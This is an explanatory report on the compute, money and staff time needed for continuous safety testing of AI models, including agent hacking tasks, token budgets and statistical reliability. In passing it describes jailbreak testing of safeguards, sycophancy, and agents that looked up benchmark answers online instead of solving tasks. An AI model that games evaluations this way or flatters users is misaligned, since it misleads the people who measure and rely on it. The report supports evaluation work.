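# Government-funded compute for safety evaluation of AI models: what continuous testing requires

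## What is a safety evaluation, and where does computing power come into it?

A safety evaluation is a structured test of an AI model. Testers give the model a set of tasks and score the results to learn what it can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user could make it do. The companies that build the models run these tests, as do outside research groups and, since 2023, governments. All of them need compute, which is the computing power it takes to run a model. A quiz uses little compute, but a test in which the model spends hours breaking into a simulated computer network can use a great deal. Public testers often have far less compute than the companies whose models they examine.

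Testers usually run a fixed set of evaluations, called an evaluation suite, so that they can compare models' scores. A run is one attempt by one model at one task. Continuous testing means running the suite when a model comes out, and again when the model, the tests or the tools around it change. Many people call a single test a "benchmark" and reserve "evaluation" for the whole exercise, according to *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network is a group of testing bodies that represents nine countries and the European Union.

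### Ability, behaviour and safeguards

A test of dangerous ability measures whether a model can do something that would cause harm if misused. A simple example is DualChem, which the testing company Scale AI released in October 2026. It contains 600 chemistry questions whose answers have both peaceful and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which typically got half the questions right, and the best got about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

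Tests of behaviour, or "propensity", measure what a model does when it could act in several ways. One well-known problem is sycophancy, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines as a tendency to flatter or validate users even when that means giving them inaccurate or harmful information. To measure whether a model tells the truth about arithmetic it can do, a tester could show it a wrong sum, add that the user feels sure of it, and count how often the model agrees.

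Developers add safeguards to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, and testers check these safeguards by trying to defeat them. In 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, tested its model GPT-6 Astra with a set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards) that asked for forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates apply only to the jailbreaks OpenAI used, and a new jailbreak could succeed more often.

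In practice the categories overlap. Scale also tested whether models refused DualChem's questions, and found that they mostly answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. A refusal can also hide an ability, because a model that refuses every question on a chemistry test scores zero even if it could have answered correctly. Testers therefore have to record whether the safeguards were on, and may have to bypass them to test ability.

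### Why governments began testing

In November 2023, the British government made its case for public testing in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that had built them. Outsiders could not verify the results, and developers followed no common standard of quality. The government argued that a state body could offer evaluations that were publicly accountable and free of commercial pressure.

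The department also argued that only governments can test for threats to national security, because such tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. To judge whether a chatbot's advice would help someone make a weapon, a tester has to know at which steps most people who try fail, and states keep part of that knowledge secret. The word "only" is slightly too strong, since Scale built DualChem with its own chemistry experts, although the government chose the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks. But the argument seems hard to dispute for the part of the work that requires secret knowledge.

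The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation in the same British department, has more than 100 technical staff and tests leading models before and after release. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025.

Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and had its current name by 12 October 2026, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

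The British founders' 2023 paper ruled out labelling any system "safe" and left release decisions to others. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* later explained that the science was too young for outside tests to establish that a system is safe. Public accountability also depends on governments publishing their findings. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

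### One question, from prompt to score

Language models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and developers measure and price the use of their models by the token. The simplest kind of test is a static benchmark, a list of fixed questions that the model answers in one reply each. One question could be about the synthesis of a protein, which one of the DualChem researchers gave as an example of a suitable topic.

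The testers' software sends the question to the model as a prompt. Where the prompt goes depends on who holds the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine its output. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, so the prompt travels through an API, an online interface for outside users, and the model runs on the developer's chips. With an open-weight model, the testers can download the weights and run the model on chips they own or rent. They would then count their compute in GPU-hours. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the type of chip that does most AI work, and a GPU-hour is one such chip in use for one hour.

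The model often writes out its reasoning before its answer, and both use tokens. A person or a program then has to mark the answer. If the question is multiple-choice, a few lines of code can compare the model's letter with the right one, which takes almost no computing power. Free-text answers need judgement, so AISI has another language model mark them, using a rubric in which subject experts set out what a good answer must contain. Staff calibrate this automatic grader against scores from human experts. The grader has to read the question, the answer and the rubric, so marking can use as many tokens as answering.

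A simple question-and-answer evaluation takes little computing power. A thousand questions at 1,000 tokens each come to a million tokens, or two million if the grader uses the same number. Models do not always give the same answer to the same question, even at the setting meant to remove randomness, so careful testers ask each question several times. Five rounds bring the total to ten million tokens. If eight GPUs together generate 2,000 tokens a second, a million tokens takes them 500 seconds, or about 1.1 GPU-hours. Real speeds vary widely with the model, the GPUs and the number of requests they handle at once.

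These calculations leave out preparation, which can use more compute than the final test. A badly worded prompt can make a capable model look weak, so testers try different instructions and settings to get the model's best performance, a process they call elicitation. They should do this on questions that don't count towards the final score; otherwise they would be fitting their method to the test questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests, as a starting point, tuning on 70 to 80% of the questions and keeping the rest for the reported result. With 1,000 questions, testers might try ten versions of the prompt on 750 of them, which would use 7.5 million tokens before grading. The final run on the other 250 questions would use 250,000 tokens.

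### One agent task, from prompt to score

In an agent benchmark, the model takes many steps and uses tools to complete a task. AISI relies heavily on "capture the flag", a format borrowed from hacking contests. Testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a target computer system, and the model has to get in and find it.

A language model on its own only produces text, so testers wrap it in a scaffold, software that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through many steps. The scaffold sends the model a description of the task and a list of the tools. The model writes a command, perhaps one that scans the network for ports that accept connections. The scaffold runs the command in a sandbox, a set of simulated machines isolated so that the model can't damage anything outside them, and sends back the output. The model reads the output and writes the next command. This repeats until the model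 submits the flag, gives up, or reaches its token budget, the most tokens the testers allow for one attempt.

Scoring takes almost no compute here, because the text either matches the flag or does not. Checking that the model solved the task without a shortcut takes more, since it may have found a solution file left in the sandbox by mistake or looked up the answer online. Testers read the logs for such shortcuts, and when there are too many logs to read, they have another model scan them, which uses more tokens. The simulated machines also need compute, though mostly from ordinary processors rather than AI chips. A hundred simultaneous runs can require a hundred separate copies of the target network.

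Running the tested model takes most of the compute. In a simple scaffold, the model keeps nothing between steps, so it processes the whole record again at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record and the task takes 200 steps, the finished record is 200,000 tokens long, but the model processes about 20 million tokens in total (1,000 at the first step, 2,000 at the second, and so on up to 200,000). Good scaffolds shorten the record as they go, and the software that runs models can save and reuse much of the work on text it has already processed, so the actual compute is lower than this total suggests. Still, a task with twice as many steps can take well over twice the compute.

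The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a job that would take a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's. The institute has checked this pattern only for hacking and software engineering, and individual tasks deviate widely from it. One of its simulated networks, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. No model it tested succeeded with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. One run at that budget uses as many tokens as thirty tests of 1,000 short questions each, not counting grading.

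A model that fails at five million tokens may succeed at fifty million, so AISI's researchers want testers to report a capability curve instead of a single score. The curve plots the model's score against the compute it was allowed to use.

### Why a model needs testing again after release

A test before release covers one version of a model with one set of tools, and both can change within weeks. Developers update their models, connect them to web search or other software, let them take in longer documents, or let customers fine-tune them, meaning train them further for their own purposes. AISI's staff list all of these as reasons to test again.

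Other changes come from outside the company. Someone publishes a better scaffold, and a model that used to fail after twenty steps now finishes the task with the same weights. Someone else finds a jailbreak that works. Developers already retest for some of this. OpenAI, for example, checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from its earlier rounds of testing to make sure that old vulnerabilities had not returned.

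Open-weight models are harder to keep track of because anyone who has downloaded one can alter it. The law firm Trowers, summarising the 2026 edition of the safety report by Bengio and colleagues, notes that safeguards on such models are easier to remove and that their use is harder to monitor. A good test result for the original release is weak evidence about a copy whose owner has trained it to stop refusing requests. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) puts open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that testers find in a closed model today will probably appear within a year in an open-weight model, which nobody can recall.

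Falling token prices increase the risk from a model even if the model stays the same. An attack that needs 30 million tokens costs $300 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, but only $30 at $1 per million. A tester who stopped at a small budget because few attackers could afford a larger one would have to test again after such a fall.

Tests also become less useful over time. The AI Security Institute reported that in 2026 two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in one of its hacking suites. The suite had no tasks that would take a person more than 12 hours, so it could no longer measure the limit of the models' abilities. Questions also leak into training data. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, which is why the company keeps DualChem's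 questions out of their reach.

Older models have no results on a replacement test, so testers have to run it on those still in use to find out whether a new model is more dangerous. This takes little compute when the questions are short. Putting DualChem's 600 questions to 30 models produces 18,000 answers, or 18 million tokens at 1,000 tokens each. A single agent task with a limit of 30 million tokens per run could use nine billion tokens if each of the 30 models runs it ten times.

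## What does it cost to test one model once?

Most of the cost of an evaluation comes from one multiplication. Grading and a few other items come on top:

cost = (tasks × runs per task × tokens per run × price per token) + grading + environments + chip time

Suppose an agent test has 100 tasks, and the model attempts each one three times. If each attempt uses 500,000 tokens at an average price of $2 per million, the 300 attempts use 150 million tokens, which cost $300. If each attempt also costs 20 cents for a grading model and 10 cents to rent the machine the agent works on, that adds $90, for a total of $390. There is no separate charge for chips because the token price already covers the developer's chips. Testers who run an open-weight model on rented chips pay for GPU-hours instead of tokens. Testers also pay for chips when the task itself needs them, for instance when the model has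 to train another model.

### What each part costs

The number of tasks in a test ranges from seven in one test of research ability to 3,000 in one quiz. Most published costs are for a single run of each task, but a reliable result usually needs repeated runs, which multiply the cost.

The number of tokens per run varies far more. A short question may take 1,000 tokens. For agents, one of the best public records comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project based at Princeton University. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports about 2.5 billion tokens over 21,730 runs, or about 115,000 per run.

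Developers charge more for output, which includes the model's reasoning, than for input, the text a model reads. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists $10 and $50 for its model, which came out in September 2026. Other models are much cheaper. OpenAI charges $2 and $10 for the use of GPT-6 Sol in ChatGPT, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.14 and $0.27 in August, according to the software developer and blogger Willison (2026).

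Agents also reread a lot of text, and developers give a large discount on text they have recently processed and kept in a cache. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for rereading it, and OpenAI charges $1. The earlier 200-step task involves processing 20 million tokens. If the model wrote half of the 200,000-token record, the task costs about $164 on Claude Fable 5.2 without caching, and a little under $10 if every reread comes from the cache. On GPT-6 Astra, it costs about $205 without caching and $27 with it. A scaffold that keeps editing the early part of the record can lose most of the discount, because the cache only helps with unchanged text.

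The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated that Anthropic's cut in its cache price from $1 to $0.25 lowered the cost of testing Claude Fable 5.1 from about $5.16 to $3.76 per task. OpenAI halves its prices for requests sent in batches, which it can answer later. This discount suits tests with fixed questions but is less useful for testing agents, because an agent has to wait for each reply before it can take its next step.

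Grading can become expensive when another model has to do it. One of Artificial Analysis' tests has 100 tasks about long professional documents, with 1,275 marking criteria in total. Each model attempts every task five times, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so a grading model may have to make 6,375 judgements for every model tested.

The environment in the formula is the agent's sandbox. Kapoor and colleagues ran hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cut the time for their evaluations from weeks to hours. At an assumed $0.50 an hour, a run that occupies one machine for 20 minutes adds about 17 cents. A simulated company network with dozens of machines would add several dollars.

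*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, assumes that an H100, a powerful Nvidia AI chip, costs $2.50 per hour and the weaker A10 costs $1.50. At the H100 rate, the 1.1 GPU-hours per million tokens in the earlier example cost about $2.80. That is ten times the price of a million output tokens from DeepSeek V4 Flash through an API. The models may differ in size, but much of such a gap comes from how busy the chips are. A company with thousands of customers can process many requests at once, which a tester with a few hundred questions cannot.

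### Fixed questions

HELM, a large static benchmark that Stanford University researchers released in 2022, shows that testing a model could be expensive even when its answers were short. It tested each model on 42 scenarios, or sets of questions. According to Hugging Face, API fees for one model ranged from $85 for a small OpenAI model to $10,926 for J1-Jumbo, a large model from AI21. For open models, the researchers measured chip time instead, which ranged from 540 to 4,200 GPU-hours per model. At $2.50 an hour, that would be $1,350 to $10,500, so the largest open models cost about as much to test as the most expensive closed one. Testing all 30 models cost roughly $100,000.

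Those fees are now out of date. The chemistry test DualChem has 600 questions. If a model wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning and answer for each, it would produce six million output tokens. That would cost $240 on Claude Fable 5.2 or $60 on GPT-6 Sol, plus a few dollars for input. Most public testers can afford this, but a suite with tens of thousands of questions could cost thousands of dollars on a model that reasons at length.

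### Agent tasks

HAL's 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 at token prices from September 2025. They covered nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The average was $1.84 per run, but costs varied widely between benchmarks. One pass, in which an agent attempts every task once, averaged $13 on a test of scientific data analysis and more than $450 on Online Mind2Web, where agents use live websites. Kapoor and colleagues never ran Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model in their study, on Online Mind2Web, because they estimated that it would cost about $20,000.

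*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) later collected the costs of 242 such evaluations from HAL, which totaled about $46,000. The table gives the cost of one pass for seven of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles airline customers' requests | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| USACO | Solves competitive programming problems | 307 | $56 | $276 |
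| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces published computational research | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| SciCode | Programs scientific algorithms | 65 | $67 | $625 |
| GAIA | Answers questions that need web searches and reasoning | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes issues in real software | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | Uses live websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |

Testing an agent on all seven benchmarks would cost about $800 if its costs were at the median and about $7,600 if they were at the top of every range. The highest figure for GAIA doesn't include discounts for cached text, so a careful tester might have paid less.

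None of these benchmarks measures a dangerous ability, and HAL does not cover cybersecurity. Runs in hacking tests can be far longer. A 30-million-token attempt at "The Last Ones", the AI Security Institute's simulated network, is about 260 times as long as HAL's average run. By the arithmetic in the 200-step example, one such attempt on Claude Fable 5.2 would cost roughly $14 with perfect caching and $250 with none.

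### Tests in which the model does research

Some evaluations measure whether a model can do AI research, which matters for safety because it could speed up the development of more capable models. These evaluations need chips for the task as well as for the model being tested.

In OpenAI's PaperBench, an agent has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, with 12 hours on an A10 chip for each. API fees for OpenAI's model o1 were about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for the set. Grading the work against 8,316 criteria with o3-mini, a cheap model, added $66 per paper, or $1,320. Hugging Face estimates the total at about $9,500, including a few hundred dollars for chips. Grading with o1 instead would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600, which is twice as much as the attempts. OpenAI also made a cheaper version that skips running the code, since many groups could not afford the full one.

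MLE-bench, also from OpenAI, consists of 75 contests from Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The agent gets 24 hours on one A10 GPU for each contest, so a single pass takes 1,800 GPU-hours, or $2,700. OpenAI's o1-preview used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens, which cost about $2,800 and brought the total to about $5,500. The same tokens would cost $1,620 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, before any caching. The chips would still cost $2,700, because lower token prices don't shorten training runs.

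RE-Bench, from the evaluation organisation METR, is cheaper because it has only seven research engineering tasks. The agent gets up to eight hours and one to six H100s for each task. Hugging Face estimates that one pass takes 56 to 336 GPU-hours and costs $140 to $840, excluding token fees.

### Why the same tasks can cost 33 times as much

According to Hugging Face, a project called Exgentic spent $22,000 running different agent set-ups on the same tasks, and the most expensive set-up cost 33 times as much as the cheapest. The range can be wider when the price of the model also varies. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, Ndzomga found costs from $0.08 per task with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1.

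Token prices explain only part of this. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same list prices for input and output and the same overall score of 53 on Artificial Analysis' suite. Yet Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. Astra produced about 27,000 tokens per task, a third as many as Fable 5.1. On a separate test of office work, it also took fewer steps (24 per task compared with 60), which reduces both output and rereading.

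The scaffold affects both. It determines how much of a web page the model sees at each step, how often it retries after an error, and when it gives up. An agent stuck in a loop can keep using tokens until it reaches its budget. Two of HAL's web agents show that a run can cost far more without completing more tasks. On Online Mind2Web, a scaffold called Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks. SeeAct, a scaffold that works from screenshots, cost $171 with GPT-5 and completed 42%.

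That comparison cannot isolate the effect of the scaffold, because the two agents also used different models. Kapoor and colleagues found that the effect of the scaffold depends on the model. Claude models did better with Browser-Use, and OpenAI's did better with SeeAct. A single standard scaffold keeps a public tester's costs down and makes models easier to compare, but it could make one developer's model look less capable than it is. Trying two scaffolds on every model roughly doubles the cost.

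Spending more does not by itself produce a better score. In HAL's most expensive run of GAIA, OpenAI's o3 in a general-purpose scaffold answered 28.5% of the questions correctly, while another agent answered 57.6% correctly for $1,686. On a test of long office projects, Claude Opus 5 clearly beat Claude Fable 5 at $17.79 per task, compared with $22.30 for Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. In 21 of the 36 cases where Kapoor and colleagues gave the same model more room to reason, its accuracy stayed the same or fell.

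This last result seems to conflict with the AI Security Institute's finding that agents achieve more with more compute. But HAL's "high" setting gave Anthropic's models only 4,096 reasoning tokens, which is tiny by late-2026 standards, while the institute studied long hacking and software tasks with budgets of millions of tokens. Newer data fit the institute's finding better, though they show diminishing returns. GPT-6 Astra has five effort settings, which control how long it reasons. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 43 at the lowest setting, 52 at medium and 57 at the highest. Going from the lowest setting to medium took 8 million more output tokens over the whole suite and gained nine points. Going from medium to the highest took another 36 million and gained five.

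### One public suite in late 2026

The Artificial Analysis suite gives a fair idea of what a broad test of a leading model now costs. It combines nine evaluations, from short questions to long projects in coding, science and office work. Including repeats, the suite has 6,252 runs, 4,000 of which are single questions.

At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra used 1.68 billion input tokens and 54.3 million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. At list price, the output costs $2,715, and the input costs $16,800 if none of it is cached or $1,680 if all of it is. One pass of the suite therefore costs between about $4,400 and $19,500 in basic token fees. The true figure is probably nearer the lower end, because most of an agent's input is text it has already processed.

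The company also publishes a weighted average cost per task, which was $6.24 for Astra in November 2026. Multiplying this by the number of runs overstates the total cost. The result is $39,000, twice the upper limit just calculated, presumably because the average gives long agent tasks much more weight than short questions. The average also changes when the suite changes. Astra's was $3.26 in September, although OpenAI's token prices were the same in both months.

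Testing the newest models on this suite has become several times more expensive within a year. In late 2025 a full run cost $859 for GPT-5.1, $1,201 for Gemini 3 Pro and $1,498 for Claude Opus 4.5, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By mid-2026 it cost $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $9,940 for Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. Artificial Analysis revised its tasks during this period, so the rise reflects both changes to the test and more expensive models.

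These figures make several of the older ones out of date. HAL's median of about $800 for seven agent benchmarks is now too low a guide to the cost of testing a leading model. Its estimate of $20,000 for Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web looks too high a guide, since that model cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. The same number of tokens would cost about $10,700 on Claude Fable 5.2. The token fees in PaperBench and MLE-bench are for models that are no longer advanced, so only the chip time those benchmarks need still applies directly.

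The price of any fixed level of AI ability falls quickly. Cottier, a researcher at the institute Epoch AI, estimated in a May 2025 talk that the price of reaching a given benchmark score drops by a factor of 9 to 900 each year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found a very fast decline. A tester could save money by waiting, but by then many more people could afford to use the ability. For this reason, Cottier argued in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (2025) that early testing is worth its price, which he put at perhaps millions of dollars a year for thorough testing.

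Time can also become a limit. The Information reported that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, told a conference panel that models may soon work on a task for weeks, and that evaluating a model could then take longer than training it. Renting more machines lets testers run many tasks at once, but it does not shorten a single task that takes three weeks.

### The work that people do

None of these sums includes wages, which can easily exceed the cost of compute. If a chemist earns $100 an hour and needs two hours to write and check each question, a set of 600 costs $120,000 to produce, 500 times the $240 it costs to run the set on one model. Testers can spread the cost of producing the questions over many models, as long as the questions stay out of training data.

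Scores often mean little without a human baseline, which shows how well skilled people do on the same tasks. The RE-Bench baseline used 71 attempts by experts. If each took the full eight hours at the same assumed wage, the baseline cost $56,800, compared with at most $840 in chip time for one pass by a model.

Engineers then have to get everything to run. Setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week until Kapoor and colleagues built shared software that cut the time to hours. The software still needed upkeep, because a change to OpenAI's API broke several scaffolds and some providers replaced a model with another version under the same name without telling anyone.

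Finally, somebody has to read the transcripts, or logs. In HAL's runs, some agents found the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. Kapoor and colleagues also learned from the transcripts that the official scaffold for TAU-bench contained examples from the test itself, and they had to discard results they had already paid for. Reading all 21,730 transcripts at ten minutes each would take about 3,600 hours, or two years of full-time work. The researchers had language models search samples for suspicious behaviour, then checked some of the flagged cases by hand. Having a model read all 2.5 billion tokens once would cost about $5,000 in input fees at GPT-6 Sol's rates and $25,000 at GPT-6 Astra's.

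## How much must a test spend before its result can be relied on?

Most of the costs so far are for one attempt at each task, with a fixed limit on tokens. If that limit is too low, the model runs out of tokens before it finishes and looks weaker than it is. With only one attempt per task, the score also depends partly on luck. For safety testing, a low token limit is probably the more serious problem, because it only makes a model look less dangerous, while luck can move the score in either direction.

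### When the token budget is too small

Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 hacking tasks within one million tokens each, 45 within ten million and 60 within 100 million. A tester who stops at ten million tokens reports 45%, which is correct for that budget but only a lower bound on what the model can do, because its capability curve is still rising. If the model had solved only 45 tasks at 100 million tokens too, 45% would be a fair estimate of its limit, at least with that scaffold.

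Testers can plot the whole curve from one set of attempts. They can run each attempt with the largest token budget they can fund, record how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded, and count the successes that fall within each smaller budget.

The main evidence on how much a test's compute budget matters comes from AISI. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models on seven tests. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public benchmarks, allowing 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, and added AISI's existing results from two hacking tests. Those tests allowed 50 million tokens for capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million for the simulated network "The Last Ones".

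When the record of an attempt grew past 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary so that the model could keep going. The model could also submit up to 999 answers. On the public benchmarks, each model made ten attempts at every task. In five, the software reported whether each answer was right, and in the other five it confirmed only that the answer was saved. Immediate feedback is realistic for a hacker, who can see whether a break-in worked, but less so for someone answering a medical question.

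The table compares scores at the budgets testers usually allow with scores at the study's larger budgets. Where the usual budget is a range, the table uses the upper end.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
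| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Real software problems | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (Hard) | Health conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks are not evidence that a small budget is enough, because their usual budgets were already large and the study at most doubled them. The AI Security Institute reports that going from one million to ten million tokens raised performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's tasks, and the average gain has a margin of 11 points either way.

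The hacking results are stronger. All ten models that attempted the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. About 8% of the tasks, or about six in a suite of 71, were solved only at ten million tokens or more. A tester with a limit of five million would have recorded all six as beyond the models' ability, and a government most needs to know about the hardest hacking tasks.

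Larger token budgets are expensive. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks, or 355 attempts in total, use at most 0.9 billion tokens if each attempt is limited to 2.5 million, and 17.8 billion if the limit is 50 million. By the earlier estimate for Claude Fable 5.2 ($14 to $250 per 30 million tokens, depending on caching), the maximum cost is $400 to $7,400 with the lower limit and $8,300 to $148,000 with the higher one. The actual cost would be lower because an attempt ends when the model succeeds.

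The AI Security Institute (AISI) still uses the smaller limit for some comparisons. In July 2026 it compared open-weight and closed models on 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It reported that recent open-weight models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A larger budget could change that gap, because some models gain more from one than others. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark in which agents judge scientific ideas, raised the limit from 15 messages to 50. Most models improved a lot, with Anthropic's Claude models gaining the most and OpenAI's GPT models levelling off earlier. Testers who choose a single budget may therefore unintentionally favour one developer's models.

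### How the budget changes the time horizon

A time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. Testers first estimate how long each task takes a skilled person. They then fit a curve to the model's success rate, which usually falls as tasks get longer, and find the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. A model with an 80% time horizon of two hours should succeed at four out of five tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

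The AI Security Institute calculated time horizons for its hacking tasks at several token budgets. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14 hours. The horizon of one recent model rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

The larger budget also made progress look faster. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. In earlier work with the smaller budget, the institute estimated that the time horizon doubled every 4.7 months. If that trend were 60% steeper, the horizon would double about every 2.9 months and grow about 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold. A government that planned its defences around the small-budget trend would expect a dangerous ability to arrive later than it did.

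This happens because long tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first. The institute took the cheapest successful attempt at each of 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, and compared the tokens used with the time a person would need. The relationship is roughly a power law:

tokens needed = constant × (human time)^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens if a is 1.0, and five times as many if a is 0.7. The institute's figures, millions of tokens for an hour's work and billions for a week's work, rise faster than this, so they are useful only as orders of magnitude.

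The formula gives a rough token budget for a new test. If a model needs at least 30 million tokens for "The Last Ones", which takes an expert 20 hours, it would need at least 130 to 240 million for a similar task that takes an expert 160 hours.

A token budget 20 times as large lengthened the time horizon of the best models only sevenfold. If tokens were the only limit, it would have grown at least 20-fold, so models presumably fail at many long tasks for other reasons, such as errors they don't detect. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, so a tester can't assume that a new model still has every ability the old one had.

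### How many attempts are enough?

Suppose a test has 50 tasks and a model solves half of them, with one attempt at each. The standard error, which measures how far such a score typically strays by chance, is

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.07

or about 7 percentage points. The usual 95% range is about two standard errors on either side, so the model's true success rate on tasks of this kind could be anywhere from 36% to 64%. If a second model takes a similar test, the standard error of the difference between them is about 10 points, and a gap of less than 20 could easily be luck. Giving both models the same tasks makes the comparison somewhat more precise, because a task that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

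Repeating the tasks removes only some of this uncertainty. If a model always solves the same 25 tasks and never solves the rest, every repeat gives the same score, and the standard error stays at 7 points because the uncertainty comes entirely from the choice of tasks. If the model instead has a 50% chance of solving each task, five attempts per task reduce the standard error to about 3 points. Real tests fall between these two cases. Adding new tasks reduces the error more reliably, but experts have to write them, while repeats take only compute.

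Repeating a test also shows whether a model is dependable. According to Hugging Face, an agent's score on TAU-bench, the test of customer service, can fall from 60% on a single attempt to 25% if it has to succeed in all eight attempts at a task. An agent with a 60% chance on every task would succeed eight times in a row less than 2% of the time, so this agent must have been reliable on some tasks and erratic on others. A single attempt at each task would not have revealed that.

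A hacker may need an AI agent to succeed only once, whereas a company that uses one to serve customers wants it to succeed every time. A model that breaks into a network on 10% of its attempts has a 57% chance of getting in at least once in eight tries, but a tester who lets it try only once has a 90% chance of seeing it fail. Even five failures in a row are weak evidence of safety, since a model with a 45% success rate would fail five times in a row about 5% of the time. To be equally confident that the success rate is below 5%, a tester needs to see about 60 failures in a row.

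With a limited budget, testers must choose between one long attempt and several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues split the tokens for one long attempt into ten shorter ones and counted a task as solved if any of them succeeded. This raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath, where the three newest models in the comparison did better with a single long attempt.

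Each extra round of attempts costs about as much as the first. HAL's single pass through its nine benchmarks cost $40,000, and Hugging Face calculated that eight passes would cost about $320,000. Running PaperBench eight times would raise the cost of testing one agent from $9,500 to $76,000.

Testers can save some of this money by deciding during the test when to stop. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool that keeps running the tasks whose results are still uncertain and stops once the estimates are precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop*, by the tool's developer, Pilditch, reports that in a test with 200 questions and ten planned attempts at each, the tool removed 57 to 97% of the attempts without changing the overall conclusions. The tool is slower to stop for weak models, for which a rare success matters most. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, by Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues,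 also recommends deciding during the test, because a fixed number of questions will either waste compute or be too small for a reliable answer.

### When a small budget is enough

More compute does not always help. In HAL's tests, modest increases in reasoning often failed to raise accuracy. On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and another ten million tokens made almost no difference. The AI Security Institute explains that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. A model answering a question about a patient's symptoms usually has nothing to check its answer against.

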